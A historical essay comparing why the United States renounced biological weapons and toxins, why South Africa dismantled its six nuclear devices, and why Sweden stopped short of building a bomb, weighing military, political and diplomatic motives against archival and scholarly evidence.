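The clause on offensive research left officials unsure how much of the remaining work should be secret. Bennett's panel asked scientists outside the government about this in *Should the United States Conduct Defensive Biological Research in Secret?*. In July 1970 a member of Kissinger's staff told him that the matter was still unclear, citing some of Kissinger's own statements as evidence. The first annual review, in 1971, identified only one subject that might need secrecy, the characteristics of systems to warn of an attack, since an enemy who knew those characteristics could evade the systems.

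### Weighing the motives

Nixon gave up biological weapons in large part because they had little military value. Laird, DuBridge, McRae and Kissinger all doubted in private that germ weapons could deter an attack or answer one in time. They had specific reasons, some of which predate the decision by months. The United States also kept nuclear weapons for large threats and chemical weapons for smaller ones, so Nixon gave up only one of several ways to retaliate.

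Mauroni argues that having nuclear weapons was a popular but insufficient reason to give up biological ones. He asks whether Washington, unable to respond in kind, would automatically escalate to nuclear war if an enemy attacked American troops with disease. Wheeler had raised the same problem. This is a fair objection to relying on nuclear weapons alone, but it does not justify keeping biological weapons, which take weeks to have any effect and so would do little to halt an attack already under way. Commanders would still have had conventional and chemical weapons.

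However, Laird's civilian staff and the scientists made the case for renunciation, and the Chiefs held out until the final meeting. If low utility were the whole explanation, one would expect the senior officers to have led the push for it. The civilians also had political reasons. On 17 November, the day before the council met, Laird told Kissinger by telephone that biological research could win support but that "biological warfare cannot be supported by anyone".

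Laird's public and private statements both show that he wanted to protect chemical weapons. Tucker suggests that Nixon, too, hoped to deflect criticism of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam while keeping the option to modernize the chemical arsenal. NSDM 35 fits this reading, since it exempts exactly the agents that American troops were using. The plan only partly worked. Public criticism of the herbicides continued, and Mauroni, who regrets the outcome, complains that Congress kept treating chemical and biological weapons as one problem and made it hard to modernize the chemical stockpile.

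Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. He told the council that he wanted a "positive public statement" presenting it as an example of the right leadership, with national security in mind. After the announcement he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on the administration's achievements. According to the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, the briefing was meant to show that Lyndon Johnson could not have won such agreements because he lacked the confidence of the people and of world leaders. Yet neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, which suggests that the prestige it brought was not very important to them later.

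Nixon could have won more praise by giving up tear gas and herbicides, which drew far more criticism than biological weapons did, but he kept both because commanders found them useful. His wish for credit therefore cannot explain why he gave up biological weapons in particular. His choice suggests that their low military value made the renunciation possible, while the public controversy and his wish for credit explain why it came in 1969.

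Some officials may have had another strategic reason, which was to discourage other states from acquiring germ weapons. These weapons are cheap, so a poor state could use them to threaten a much richer one, and a country with a large nuclear lead has an interest in keeping them discredited. Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon was deliberately misleading other governments by signaling that the weapons were not worth having, although the Pacific trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. The documentary evidence for this motive is thin. At the October meeting Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everybody agreed that they could, but the minutes do not record anyone concluding that renunciation would therefore slow their spread. The reasoning is sound, and it may have influenced officials in conversations that nobody wrote down.

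Nixon did not give up biological weapons to save money. The program was cheap by Pentagon standards, and Wheeler cited its low cost as a reason to keep it.

Moral objections are hard to find in the private discussions. In October, Kissinger asked whether moral concerns would keep the United States from using biological weapons first, even if it could conceal the attack. Spiers answered that he could imagine circumstances for using them first, though he thought nuclear weapons would also be in use by then. Laird's remark about what people would support suggests that officials saw the public's revulsion mainly as a political constraint.

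### Was the public explanation true?

Nixon gave a different reason in his statement. He said biological weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and might "produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations". Tucker calls these reasons demonstrably false. The trials had shown that clouds of bacteria behave fairly predictably in many kinds of weather, and none of the agents in the American stockpile spread from person to person.

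Tucker is largely right that the stockpiled agents were not contagious, though mosquitoes can carry the encephalitis virus between horses and people. His first point is weaker. A trial can show how far a cloud will drift and how many monkeys it infects, but McRae told the Review Group that nobody had good evidence of how well the weapons would work in war.

The minutes also suggest that the officials believed the claim about epidemics. When Kissinger asked in October whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to Eastern Europe, Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared. He did not mention that the stockpiled agents were not contagious. McRae, a scientist, preferred chemical incapacitants partly because they were not contagious, and DuBridge raised the possibility of epidemics with Nixon himself. The public rationale therefore described the American arsenal poorly, but Nixon's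 advisers probably believed it. The danger was also real for other agents that a state might develop, such as smallpox.

### Toxins: a second decision to protect the first

Nixon's announcement did not settle the status of toxins. Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* studies the renunciation of germs and toxins as a single process. The decision on toxins is a useful check on the motives behind the decision on germs. Toxins cannot spread from person to person, so fear of epidemics gave no reason to renounce them.

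The toxin stock was also modest. In December 1969 Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff listed 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal toxin, and research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the staphylococcal toxin, which incapacitates, was worth developing. Guhin recommended classing toxins as chemicals and judging them by their usefulness as chemical weapons. DuBridge agreed with the classification because he defined biological agents as those that replicate, which toxins do not.

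By then the dispute had become public. The New York Times reported in December that agencies disagreed over whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a separate study, and in January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper of his own, *What Policy for Toxins?*

One middle course was for the United States to stop making toxins from bacteria but keep the option of making them by chemical synthesis. Laird favoured it, DuBridge also wanted to keep an option open, and Kissinger at first leaned the same way. The Joint Chiefs wanted to be free to use either method. But David Packard, Laird's deputy, admitted in a memorandum of 12 February that American chemists could not yet synthesize toxins. For the time being, any new stock would have had to come from bacteria grown in plants much like the one Nixon had promised to give up.

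Nixon rejected the middle course. On 20 February 1970 he issued NSDM 44, which renounced the use of toxins in war however they were made and kept only defensive research. He did so largely to keep the November 1969 decision credible. He had been widely praised for renouncing germ warfare, and would have found it awkward to explain why the Army was still filling cartridges with botulinum toxin. DuBridge had already warned Kissinger in December that the government needed to show the world that it would carry out its new policies, and had suggested publicizing the destruction of the stocks.

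Reputation mattered more in 1970 than in 1969. Few officers cared about toxins, so the military again lost little. But while Nixon had followed the advice of Laird and the scientists in 1969, in 1970 he gave up more than they had recommended. His public promise had become a reason to avoid anything that looked like an exception.

### Destruction, and the way to a treaty

In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all biological agents, toxins and the munitions that held them. He proposed to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million and to hand the laboratories at Fort Detrick and the plant at Pine Bluff to the civilian health department. Giving up Pine Bluff meant losing the option of resuming production in a month. In the October meeting Vannoy had accepted that in wartime the government might adapt commercial drug plants to shorten the two or three years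 it would otherwise need to resume production. The United States therefore kept some ability to make the weapons again, but much less than before.

The Army destroyed its stocks over the next three years. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that the CIA had kept a collection of biological agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's orders, including 100 grams of anthrax as well as smallpox and shellfish toxin. The collection was tiny compared with the Army's former stocks.

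The decision removed an obstacle to an international treaty. Britain had presented its draft ban on biological weapons on 10 July 1969, before Nixon decided. Spiers told the Review Group in October that the draft had little support, mainly because it left out chemical weapons, which many governments wanted to ban at the same time. Inspection was another difficulty. Vannoy said that without site visits the United States could not tell whether another country was producing biological weapons.

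At the same meeting, William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would matter less if the United States was limiting itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that once the United States had made that choice unilaterally, it could support the treaty for whatever restraint the ban obtained from other states. A state that has already decided to give up a weapon loses nothing more by signing a ban, even if it cannot check whether others comply.

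In NSDM 35 Nixon endorsed the principles of the British draft, which treated biological weapons separately from chemical ones, as Laird had wanted for his own reasons. The Soviet Union, which had insisted on a joint ban, accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone in 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, though it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Tucker believes that many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them by ending its own program. Nobody can test that claim directly, but it is consistent with the advice Nixon received, since his officials agreed that countries unable to build a nuclear bomb could acquire biological weapons.

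## Why did South Africa dismantle its nuclear weapons?

In 1969, South Africa's Atomic Energy Board set up a committee to study whether nuclear explosives could be useful in mining. By 1989 the country had six nuclear devices, which its government dismantled in 1990 and 1991. The government represented a white minority and ruled under apartheid, a system of racial segregation that denied the black majority the vote. In 1990 it also began talks with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, which won the first election open to all South Africans in 1994. Historians therefore disagree about whether the government gave up the bomb because of events abroad or because it expected to lose power at home.

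### From mining explosives to weapons

The minister of mining authorised secret research on a nuclear explosive in March 1971, officially for peaceful purposes. Sources disagree about when the aim became a weapon. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), IAEA inspectors date the change to 1974, when Prime Minister John Vorster approved a limited deterrent. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), an annotated chronology, also lists later dates. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, puts the change in 1977, and officials of Armscor, the state arms company, put it in October 1978.

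The foreign threat that South African leaders later cited explains the program better if the decision to build weapons dates from 1978 rather than 1974. A coup in Portugal in April 1974 opened the way to independence for Angola and Mozambique, two Portuguese colonies that South Africa had regarded as a buffer. Cuban troops did not start building up in Angola until 1975.

South African engineers had been developing their own way of enriching uranium since the 1960s. Their pilot plant near Pretoria, the Y-plant, came fully into operation in 1977 and produced its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium in January 1978. South Africa had already drilled two test shafts in the Kalahari desert and planned a rehearsal there for August 1977. Because the plant had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium, the rehearsal was to use a core of depleted uranium, which cannot sustain an explosive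 chain reaction. A Soviet satellite spotted the site on 30 July, and the Soviet Union told the United States. Under international pressure, South Africa covered the shafts with concrete slabs and left the site.

All six devices used the simplest design, the gun type, in which a propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another so that together they sustain a chain reaction. Each held 55 kilograms of uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates their yield at 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb.

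The first device, finished in November 1979, was meant only for an underground test to show the world that South Africa had the bomb, and nobody adapted it for an aircraft. Armscor took over production that year and completed a deliverable prototype in December 1982. Its engineers then spent years making sure the bombs would be safe and secure in storage, in flight and in accidents, so they did not finish the first production model until August 1987. They had finished four more by November 1989, along with the uranium core for a seventh device. By the IAEA's account, the arsenal then consisted of one demonstration device and five bombs that a modified Buccaneer aircraft could carry, the oldest of which was little more than two years old.

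The government had limited the program well before it ended. In September 1985 President P. W. Botha capped it at seven gun-type devices and stopped work on plutonium weapons, though research on more advanced designs continued. Armscor still intended to replace all seven devices by 2000 and had drawn up plans for a mobile ballistic missile that the government had not approved.

The program was cheap. *White Elephants* (Babbage 2004) reports that officials put its total cost at 750 million rand, less than half a per cent of the defence budget. That came to about 70 million rand a year, including the Y-plant. The ANC disputed the figure, claiming that the government had hidden millions more in other budgets. About 400 people worked on the program at its height.

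### A strategy for frightening allies

South Africa's leaders wanted the bombs as a way to bring the United States and other Western powers to their aid if Soviet-backed forces threatened South Africa or Namibia, the neighbouring territory it controlled. They did not expect to use them in battle. Under their plan, the government would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If an invasion threatened, it would secretly tell Western governments about the bombs, hoping that they would step in to defuse the crisis. If that failed, it would announce the weapons or test one underground, then explode one over the ocean 1,000 kilometres to the south, and finally threaten to use them on the battlefield.

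Barletta and Ellington date a shorter version of this plan to 1978. Babbage gives a later date, citing the political scientist Peter Liberman, who interviewed dozens of South African nuclear policymakers for *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001). In Liberman's account, André Buys, who managed Armscor's weapons plant, formed a group in 1983 because "nobody had actually sat down and worked out a proper strategy", and the government approved its plan in 1986 or 1987. The group may have just filled out an earlier sketch. Even so, the engineers had been building bombs for several years before anyone decided in detail what the government would do with them. The armed forces had little say in this.

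The government took the plan seriously enough to maintain it. Between June and October 1988, Armscor built a concrete floor and a hangar over one of the Kalahari shafts to check that the shaft was still usable for a test. During the same months, South African diplomats were negotiating an end to the war in Angola.

### How the program ended

South African troops had been fighting in Angola since 1975, and in 1987 they reached a stalemate with Cuban and Angolan forces at the town of Cuito Cuanavale. Talks to end the war began in March 1988. On 22 December, Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed an agreement in New York that provided for Namibia's independence and the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops.

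Botha had a stroke in January 1989 and gave up the leadership of the governing National Party, which F. W. de Klerk narrowly won. Botha resigned as president in August, and de Klerk was elected to succeed him on 14 September. Within two weeks de Klerk appointed a committee of senior officials from Armscor, the Atomic Energy Corporation and the armed forces to review the program. In November the committee recommended scrapping the program and the weapons while keeping both the bombs and their dismantling secret. The government agreed and stopped production.

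The Y-plant closed on 1 February 1990. That month de Klerk also lifted the ban on the ANC and released Nelson Mandela from prison. On 26 February he signed the order to dismantle the weapons, melt down their uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation.

When the dismantling plan was ready in July, de Klerk chose to take apart one whole device at a time. Destroying half of every device first would have disabled the arsenal sooner, but the slower method left South Africa with a deterrent until the last bomb was gone. Wynand Mouton, the retired physicist de Klerk appointed to audit the work, thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to the decision to disarm.

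South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Armscor returned the last of the weapons uranium on 6 September, ten days before an agreement opening the country's nuclear sites to the IAEA took effect.

The treaty did not require South Africa to reveal that it had once had bombs, and for almost two years it did not. The discovery of Iraq's secret program had cast doubt on IAEA inspections, and both the ANC and the United States suspected that Pretoria was hiding enriched uranium. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk disclosed the program to parliament. In his address (De Klerk 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*), he complained that a near-campaign of press allegations was damaging the country's nuclear exports. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, he had waited until after a referendum among white voters in March 1992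 because he was wary of the Conservative Party, which opposed his reforms from the right. But he then waited another year, so the referendum can explain only part of the delay.

### How inspectors checked the account

Officials had destroyed most of the weapon designs and policy papers before the speech, but they had kept the enrichment plant's operating records and uranium accounts. The IAEA needed these records most, because any hidden bomb would require undeclared nuclear material.

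Inspectors started work in November 1991, before the government had told them about the bombs. They first compared the amount of uranium-235 fed into the pilot plant with the amount in the enriched uranium and waste that came out. The amounts did not match at first, which could have meant that some highly enriched uranium was missing. The inspectors then studied thousands of records of the plant's daily operation and shutdowns, along with technical reports on chemical losses specific to its mixture of gases. By September 1993 they had reduced the gap enough to conclude that the plant's possible output was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

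After the disclosure, weapons experts joined the team. They compared the accounts of Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation and concluded that the bomb makers had returned all the highly enriched uranium they received. They checked handwritten lists of dismantled parts against the log books engineers had kept while building each weapon and the identification numbers on surviving parts. They also interviewed staff and visited every site they asked to see, including some the government had not listed. In July 1993 Armscor filled the Kalahari shafts with concrete while inspectors watched.

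The evidence had gaps. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental devices, or of how workers had dismantled the demonstration device. A discrepancy at a larger plant, which made fuel for power reactors, was still unexplained in September 1993. De Klerk had assured parliament that all the hardware and design information was gone, but in April 1993 inspectors found that some parts, photographs and drawings could still reveal sensitive dimensions, and recommended destroying them.

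Much of the South African uranium that seemed to be missing had probably been in the bombs. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reported the view of Gary Milhollin, an American specialist, that six bombs would have needed 150 kilograms, leaving 250 kilograms unaccounted for. But the six devices held 55 kilograms each, or 330 kilograms in total. A seventh core of the same size would bring the total to 385, close to the 400 implied by his figures.

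### Had the threat gone away?

De Klerk said publicly that South Africa gave up its weapons because the threat had receded. The agreement of December 1988 supports this explanation better than the fall of the Berlin Wall, which came too late to prompt his review. The government was also cutting defence in general, and Babbage reports that military spending fell by 40 per cent between 1989 and 1993.

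The foreign ministry had been arguing against the bomb before any of these changes were certain. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, describe a memorandum from South Africa's diplomatic archives, written in September 1988 while Cuban troops were still in Angola. Its author, probably Foreign Minister Pik Botha (no relation of the president) or his most senior official, saw little military use for the bomb and asked against whom anyone could use it in thinly populated Africa. He warned that fallout would harm the whole region and that an attack would bring a response that would destroy the South African government. He added that the deterrent had stopped neither ANC attacks nor foreign sanctions, and that the superpowers might strike first if South Africa revealed its bombs to force them to intervene.

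William Long and Suzette Grillot, two political scientists whom Babbage cites, similarly argue that South Africa's conventional forces were far stronger than those of its neighbours, and that the real danger was a revolt at home, which nuclear weapons could not deter. Their point about conventional strength is less certain. Van Wyk and Möser describe a battle in Angola in the winter of 1983–84 in which South African troops were outnumbered six to one. They suggest that it made the army doubt its conventional strength and may have sped up work on the bomb.

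Babbage's main objection is that a smaller threat does not explain why the government destroyed everything. The weapons were cheap and secret, so keeping a few would have cost little and would not have endangered the government. She adds that no other state has scrapped its whole arsenal when a threat disappeared. But hardly any other nuclear power has seen its main foreign threat vanish so completely. South Africa also gave up less than she implies. It kept its uranium and its knowledge of enrichment, as one would expect if the government thought the threat might return.

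### Did a new president overrule the program's backers?

The 1988 memorandum shows that the government was divided. Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation still favoured a military use of nuclear technology, and Armscor wanted to develop the weapons further. Under P. W. Botha, soldiers and intelligence officials had more influence than diplomats. Pik Botha, the foreign minister, later said that he had urged the president to dismantle the bombs in the late 1980s and then made the same case to de Klerk. The foreign ministry gained influence after it led the negotiations over Namibia.

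At a meeting in September 1989, de Klerk told senior colleagues that South Africa had to end apartheid and give up the bomb to rejoin the international community. The expert committee did not report until November, so its members were probably advising him more on how to end the program than on whether to end it.

The program's supporters had lost much of their enthusiasm by then. A foreign ministry official's record of a lunch with the Atomic Energy Corporation on 14 November 1989 shows that the corporation now wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to van Wyk and Möser, Armscor also saw a better future in satellites and conventional delivery systems. De Klerk, who could have overruled any opponents, told Möser in 2017 that nobody had argued forcefully against him and that the change in the region had left possible opponents without arguments.

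It is hard to establish whether de Klerk had always disliked the bomb. He later said he had had misgivings since he was minister responsible for mines and energy, because he found it unspeakable to think of destroying a neighbour's city. Van Wyk and Möser, who describe this as playing "the moral card", list him as a member of the cabinet committee that ran the program from 1978, and their evidence for his early doubts is his own recollection. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, criticised Liberman for neglecting the psychology of leaders. They have a point, since another president might have waited, but de Klerk's beliefs cannot explain why so few people resisted him.

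### Was it a way out of isolation?

By 1989 South Africa faced a United Nations arms embargo and severe American economic sanctions. It had also lost its seat on the IAEA's governing board and been shut out of the agency's General Conference. When de Klerk took office, Pik Botha told him that freeing Mandela and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons would improve relations with the world. Some rewards came quickly. South Africa returned to the General Conference in September 1991 after twelve years' absence, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions.

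South Africa's wish to end its isolation predates de Klerk's presidency. In July 1988 its government asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for talks about joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three months earlier, CIA analysts (1988) had predicted that it would probably join in order to keep its IAEA membership, improve its nuclear trade and regain recognition as an advanced nuclear state. They also warned that the benefits would be limited, because most of the sanctions were a response to apartheid. Giving up the bomb could help end South Africa's isolation only as part of a larger political change, which is how de Klerk presented it in September 1989.

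South Africa dismantled its weapons in secret, although a government seeking credit abroad would normally announce what it was giving up. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty brought most of the available benefits without an announcement. The treaty allowed South Africa no bombs, so the wish to join can explain why the government destroyed every weapon, which Babbage thinks the threat cannot explain.

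The government bargained for more than a year over signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It wanted its full rights in the IAEA restored and neighbouring states to sign as well. Niel Barnard, the head of the intelligence service, listed concessions he thought the West should grant, but nobody passed the list on to Washington or London. According to MacKinnon's review *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid* (2025), Möser found that the United States and the Soviet Union together pressed the neighbours to sign in order to get South Africa to join. De Klerk could then show right-wing critics that he had won something in return.

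Armscor was already taking the bombs apart while this bargaining went on. De Klerk made signing the treaty conditional on concessions, but he did not set that condition for dismantling the weapons. Outside pressure may have shaped his view of the bomb, but he did not trade the weapons for any particular promise.

### Did the government fear an ANC bomb?

Babbage thinks the main reason was domestic. In her view, de Klerk and his colleagues expected a black-majority government and wanted to stop it from using the weapons or passing on the technology. She draws on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who argues that new democracies join human rights treaties partly to bind whoever governs after them. In her account, the apartheid government constrained the ANC in the same way by destroying the bombs and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

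Some evidence from the time suggests that the government dismantled the weapons partly to keep them from the ANC. An official who recorded a lunch in November 1989 noted that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon because the ANC might take over the government. Barnard later said the danger of the bombs passing to the ANC was an important reason for dismantling them, and mentioned Mandela's friendship with the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. Stumpf and Pik Botha both recalled that some people in the ANC wanted an African nuclear capability. In 1993, before the election, parliament made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear weapons. This is consistent with wanting to bind the next government, although the government also wanted to convince foreign skeptics and suppliers that the program was over.

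De Klerk never gave fear of what the ANC might do with the weapons as a reason for dismantling them. Stumpf, who helped dismantle them, said that this "was not the factor" for the president, and that he never had the impression de Klerk feared the ANC would act irresponsibly. By his account, the transfer of power was difficult enough already, and nobody knew how to hand over nuclear bombs in the middle of it. This reason also concerns the succession, but it is much milder than fear of the ANC.

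The fate of the uranium also weakens Babbage's explanation. If de Klerk had mainly feared an ANC bomb, he would probably have disposed of the uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make. He left it in the country, though under inspection, which would at least have exposed any attempt to use it. The ANC's conduct gave little cause for alarm, since in 1993 it welcomed South Africa's membership of the treaty and demanded fuller disclosure.

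Möser's conclusions on this point are hard to reconcile. His 2019 article with van Wyk includes both the lunch record and Barnard's remark. Yet MacKinnon reports that in the later book Möser concedes the worry may have existed, but found no evidence in the archives or his interviews that it was a motive. He may have meant that nothing ties the worry to de Klerk's decision. The lunch record concerns one agency's views on the treaty, and Barnard was speaking years afterwards. MacKinnon also criticises the book for paying little attention to black politics and suggests that ANC records might reveal more.

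### What the interviews and archives add

Liberman compared three explanations in 2001 and found partial support for each. The first, a foreign threat, correctly but weakly predicts that South Africa would build the bomb and roughly when it would give it up, because the threat was remote and the weapons were of limited use. The confusion over strategy also does not fit a government responding to a clear danger. The second, organizational politics, explains some of the influence of the nuclear agencies, which secrecy protected from scrutiny. But the armed forces were ambivalent about the bomb, and politicians made the main decisions to build it and to scrap it. The third, based on economic incentives and the government's sensitivity to outside pressure, also fits the evidence. Liberman warned that the case is a poor test of the three explanations because their predictions are weak and overlap.

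The newer archival work mainly clarifies the order of events. Liberman's emphasis on politicians still holds, since nothing happened until de Klerk became president. But the 1988 memorandum and that summer's treaty talks show that the foreign ministry had prepared the case against the bomb before he took office. Möser's *Disarming Apartheid* (2024) also reconstructs the treaty negotiations from South African and foreign records. This makes it possible to separate the decision to destroy the weapons, settled within about five months, from the decision to sign, which took until the summer of 1991. *Disarmament dividend* (2025), a summary of Möser's recent work by the German research group VeSPoTec, lists moral conviction as a reason alongside domestic conditions and a favourable international setting.

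De Klerk most plausibly gave up the bomb to help restore South Africa's normal relations with other countries. The bomb had never had much military value, and the main foreign threat was fading. The approaching change of government gave officials another reason to finish quickly. It is unlikely to have been the main reason for disarmament, because the foreign ministry was already making the case for disarmament in 1988, when the ANC was still banned and Mandela was in prison.

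## Why did Sweden stop short of a nuclear weapon?

Sweden gave up the option of building nuclear weapons far more slowly than the United States gave up its germ weapons or South Africa gave up its nuclear arsenal. From 1956 to 1966 the government kept putting off a decision on whether to build the weapons, while its scientists kept preparing to make them. By the time parliament agreed in 1968 that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, few people in power still wanted them, even though Sweden belonged to no military alliance and still faced the danger of Soviet invasion that had first drawn its officers to the bomb.

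### Bombs as a by-product of electricity

Eleven days after the attack on Hiroshima, Sweden's commander-in-chief asked the country's new defence research agency, FOA, for an account of the atomic bomb. That December Gustaf Ljunggren, who headed FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for electricity and take plutonium from them as a by-product, an idea that shaped the whole program. The Americans had done the reverse, developing the bomb first and then civilian nuclear power out of that work. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) traces Ljunggren's plan through FOA's declassified files.

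In 1947 the government set up a state-controlled company, Atomenergi, to develop nuclear power. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA studied the weapon while Atomenergi worked on the reactors and fuel. Sweden had few nuclear scientists, so it made sense to share them. The arrangement also suited politicians who had not decided whether to build a bomb. In 1955 FOA pointed out that most of the money spent on a plutonium program would still benefit civilian power if Sweden decided against the bomb.

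The plan depended on heavy water. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Ordinary water does this but also absorbs many neutrons, so a reactor that uses it, called a light-water reactor, needs enriched fuel. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. Sweden had large deposits of low-grade uranium, and American export controls made it hard to import any for weapons. With heavy water, Sweden could hope to run its reactors on its own uranium, without foreign inspectors.

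A reactor has to be run differently for weapons than for power. The longer fuel stays inside, the more of its plutonium turns into plutonium-240, an isotope that can start the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. FOA wanted plutonium with no more than 2 per cent of this isotope, so operators would have had to change the fuel often, which complicates power production. In January 1958 Atomenergi reported that a reactor built only for weapons would be technically and economically better than one that served both purposes.

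FOA planned about 100 tactical weapons, each weighing roughly 100 kilograms, light enough for a missile or a torpedo. Sweden built two heavy-water reactors, Ågesta near Stockholm and Marviken near Norrköping. In 1961 military planners calculated that Ågesta could supply enough plutonium for two weapons a year, so the full arsenal would have taken fifty years. In 1962 a study group preferred Marviken.

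The estimates that Jonter found in the files show how little progress the program made toward a finished bomb:

| Year of estimate | First weapon expected | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 1956 or later | 8 years, probably more |
| 1955 | 1963 to 1965 | 8 to 10 years |
| 1958 | 1966 | About 8 years |
| 1962 | 1972 | About 10 years |
| 1965 | 1970 or 1971 | 5.5 years from a decision |

In 1968 the production chain lacked only a reprocessing plant and a secure supply of heavy water, the two things the civilian program did not supply. Atomenergi had bought 26 tons of heavy water from the United States, but using it for weapons would have violated a 1956 cooperation agreement. Norway could not guarantee enough, and Sweden never built the heavy-water plant it had planned at Ljungaverk. The civilian program did not expect to need a reprocessing plant before 1975, and Sweden could use a shared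 European one in Belgium. Atomenergi bought land on the west coast for a reprocessing plant but did not build it.

### The commander's call and the governing party's split

Until the mid-1950s only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the bomb. In 1954 the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called publicly for Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons, mainly to use against an invading force but also as a deterrent. The parties then had to take positions. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals were sympathetic but uncommitted, and the Centre Party had not decided. The Social Democrats, who led the government, were divided.

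Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first wanted Sweden to have nuclear weapons. He had studied physics at university, and he discussed nuclear research with his old friend Torsten Gustafson, a physics professor, and with Nobel laureates such as Niels Bohr. His foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed the bomb, as did Inga Thorsson, who led the Social Democrats' women's federation.

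In February 1956 Erlander asked the party board to wait, saying that the government did not yet know enough about how to make the weapons and that a Swedish decision to build them might complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Thorsson announced that her federation would oppose the bomb in public, and she and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, walked out in protest. The board still agreed to put off a decision until 1958.

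Both sides could accept this. Opponents gained time to campaign and to work for disarmament, while supporters could continue the technical preparations. Erlander soon changed his mind. Jonter's Japanese-language paper *スウェーデンと原爆* (ヨンテル 2020) quotes a December 1957 diary entry by Undén, which records Erlander telling him that he had moved from favouring tactical nuclear weapons to almost the opposite view. Erlander did not say so publicly, and Jonter thinks he stayed neutral to bring his party and its likely allies to an agreement. A harsher reading is that he knew which side he wanted to win and used the delay to help it. His actions fit either reading, since he went on funding research that kept the option of a weapon open.

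### What "protection research" covered

By 1958 FOA had two research programmes ready for parliament. The "device programme" would prepare a Swedish weapon, and the "protection programme" would study defence against nuclear attack. From 1959 to 1965, the device programme would cost about 120 million kronor and employ 395 people, while the protection programme would cost about 100 million and employ 283. The protection programme also included making plutonium, though not necessarily of weapons grade. In July 1958 parliament chose the protection programme, which cost only a sixth less because much of the work was the same.

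A party committee chaired by Erlander with members from both sides then looked for a lasting compromise. Its secretary, Olof Palme, who later succeeded Erlander as prime minister, proposed broader protection research while the decision was postponed. In December 1959 the committee concluded that Sweden could wait until at least the mid-1960s, when international developments should show whether it could be safe without the bomb. Scientists could meanwhile study weapons, but not with the direct aim of making them. The Liberals and the Centre Party adopted similar positions within days, so only the Conservatives still supported the commander-in-chief.

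Palme's compromise depended on a boundary that nobody could draw clearly. In 1960 the government ordered FOA not to do research aimed at producing technical or economic data for making nuclear weapons. That spring and summer Atomenergi gave FOA detailed plans for a plutonium factory, including costs and staff numbers. Two years later FOA's orders no longer included the prohibition. Jonter suspects that ministers did not want to risk asking parliament for wider permission, because opposition to the bomb was growing.

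Swedes later argued over whether this amounted to deception. In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson claimed that a small group of ministers, officers and scientists had misled the public and parliament, and that by 1965 Sweden was six months from a bomb. A government inquiry by the lawyer Olof Forssberg, published in 1987, rejected almost all of this and found that FOA had always kept to its limits. Jonter takes a position between the two. Parliament had never banned every preparation, and its defence committee had the right to see the secret papers. But FOA overstepped its orders at least a couple of times, and the defence minister must have known. Larsson's six-month estimate is not credible, since the military's own estimate in 1965 was five and a half years and Sweden had no plant to separate the plutonium.

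### The campaign against the bomb

Thorsson organised meetings around the country, and labour unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups also came out against the weapons. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons (AMSA). AMSA recruited across the political spectrum and sent prominent speakers to debates. It kept communists off its platforms and out of leading positions so that opponents could not discredit it as a Soviet front. The press published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959.

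In a memorandum to other ministers, Undén argued that a Swedish bomb would make the country less safe because it could provoke a pre-emptive Soviet nuclear strike, an argument that did not depend on pacifism. He also pressed for disarmament at the United Nations, which gave opponents of the bomb an alternative policy to offer.

In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported acquiring nuclear weapons, 36 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent were unsure. By 1965, 17 per cent were in favour, 69 per cent were against and 14 per cent were unsure. The undecided share fell by only ten points, so most of the opposition's net gain corresponded to the fall in support. In a 1967 poll, 19 per cent were in favour and 73 per cent against.

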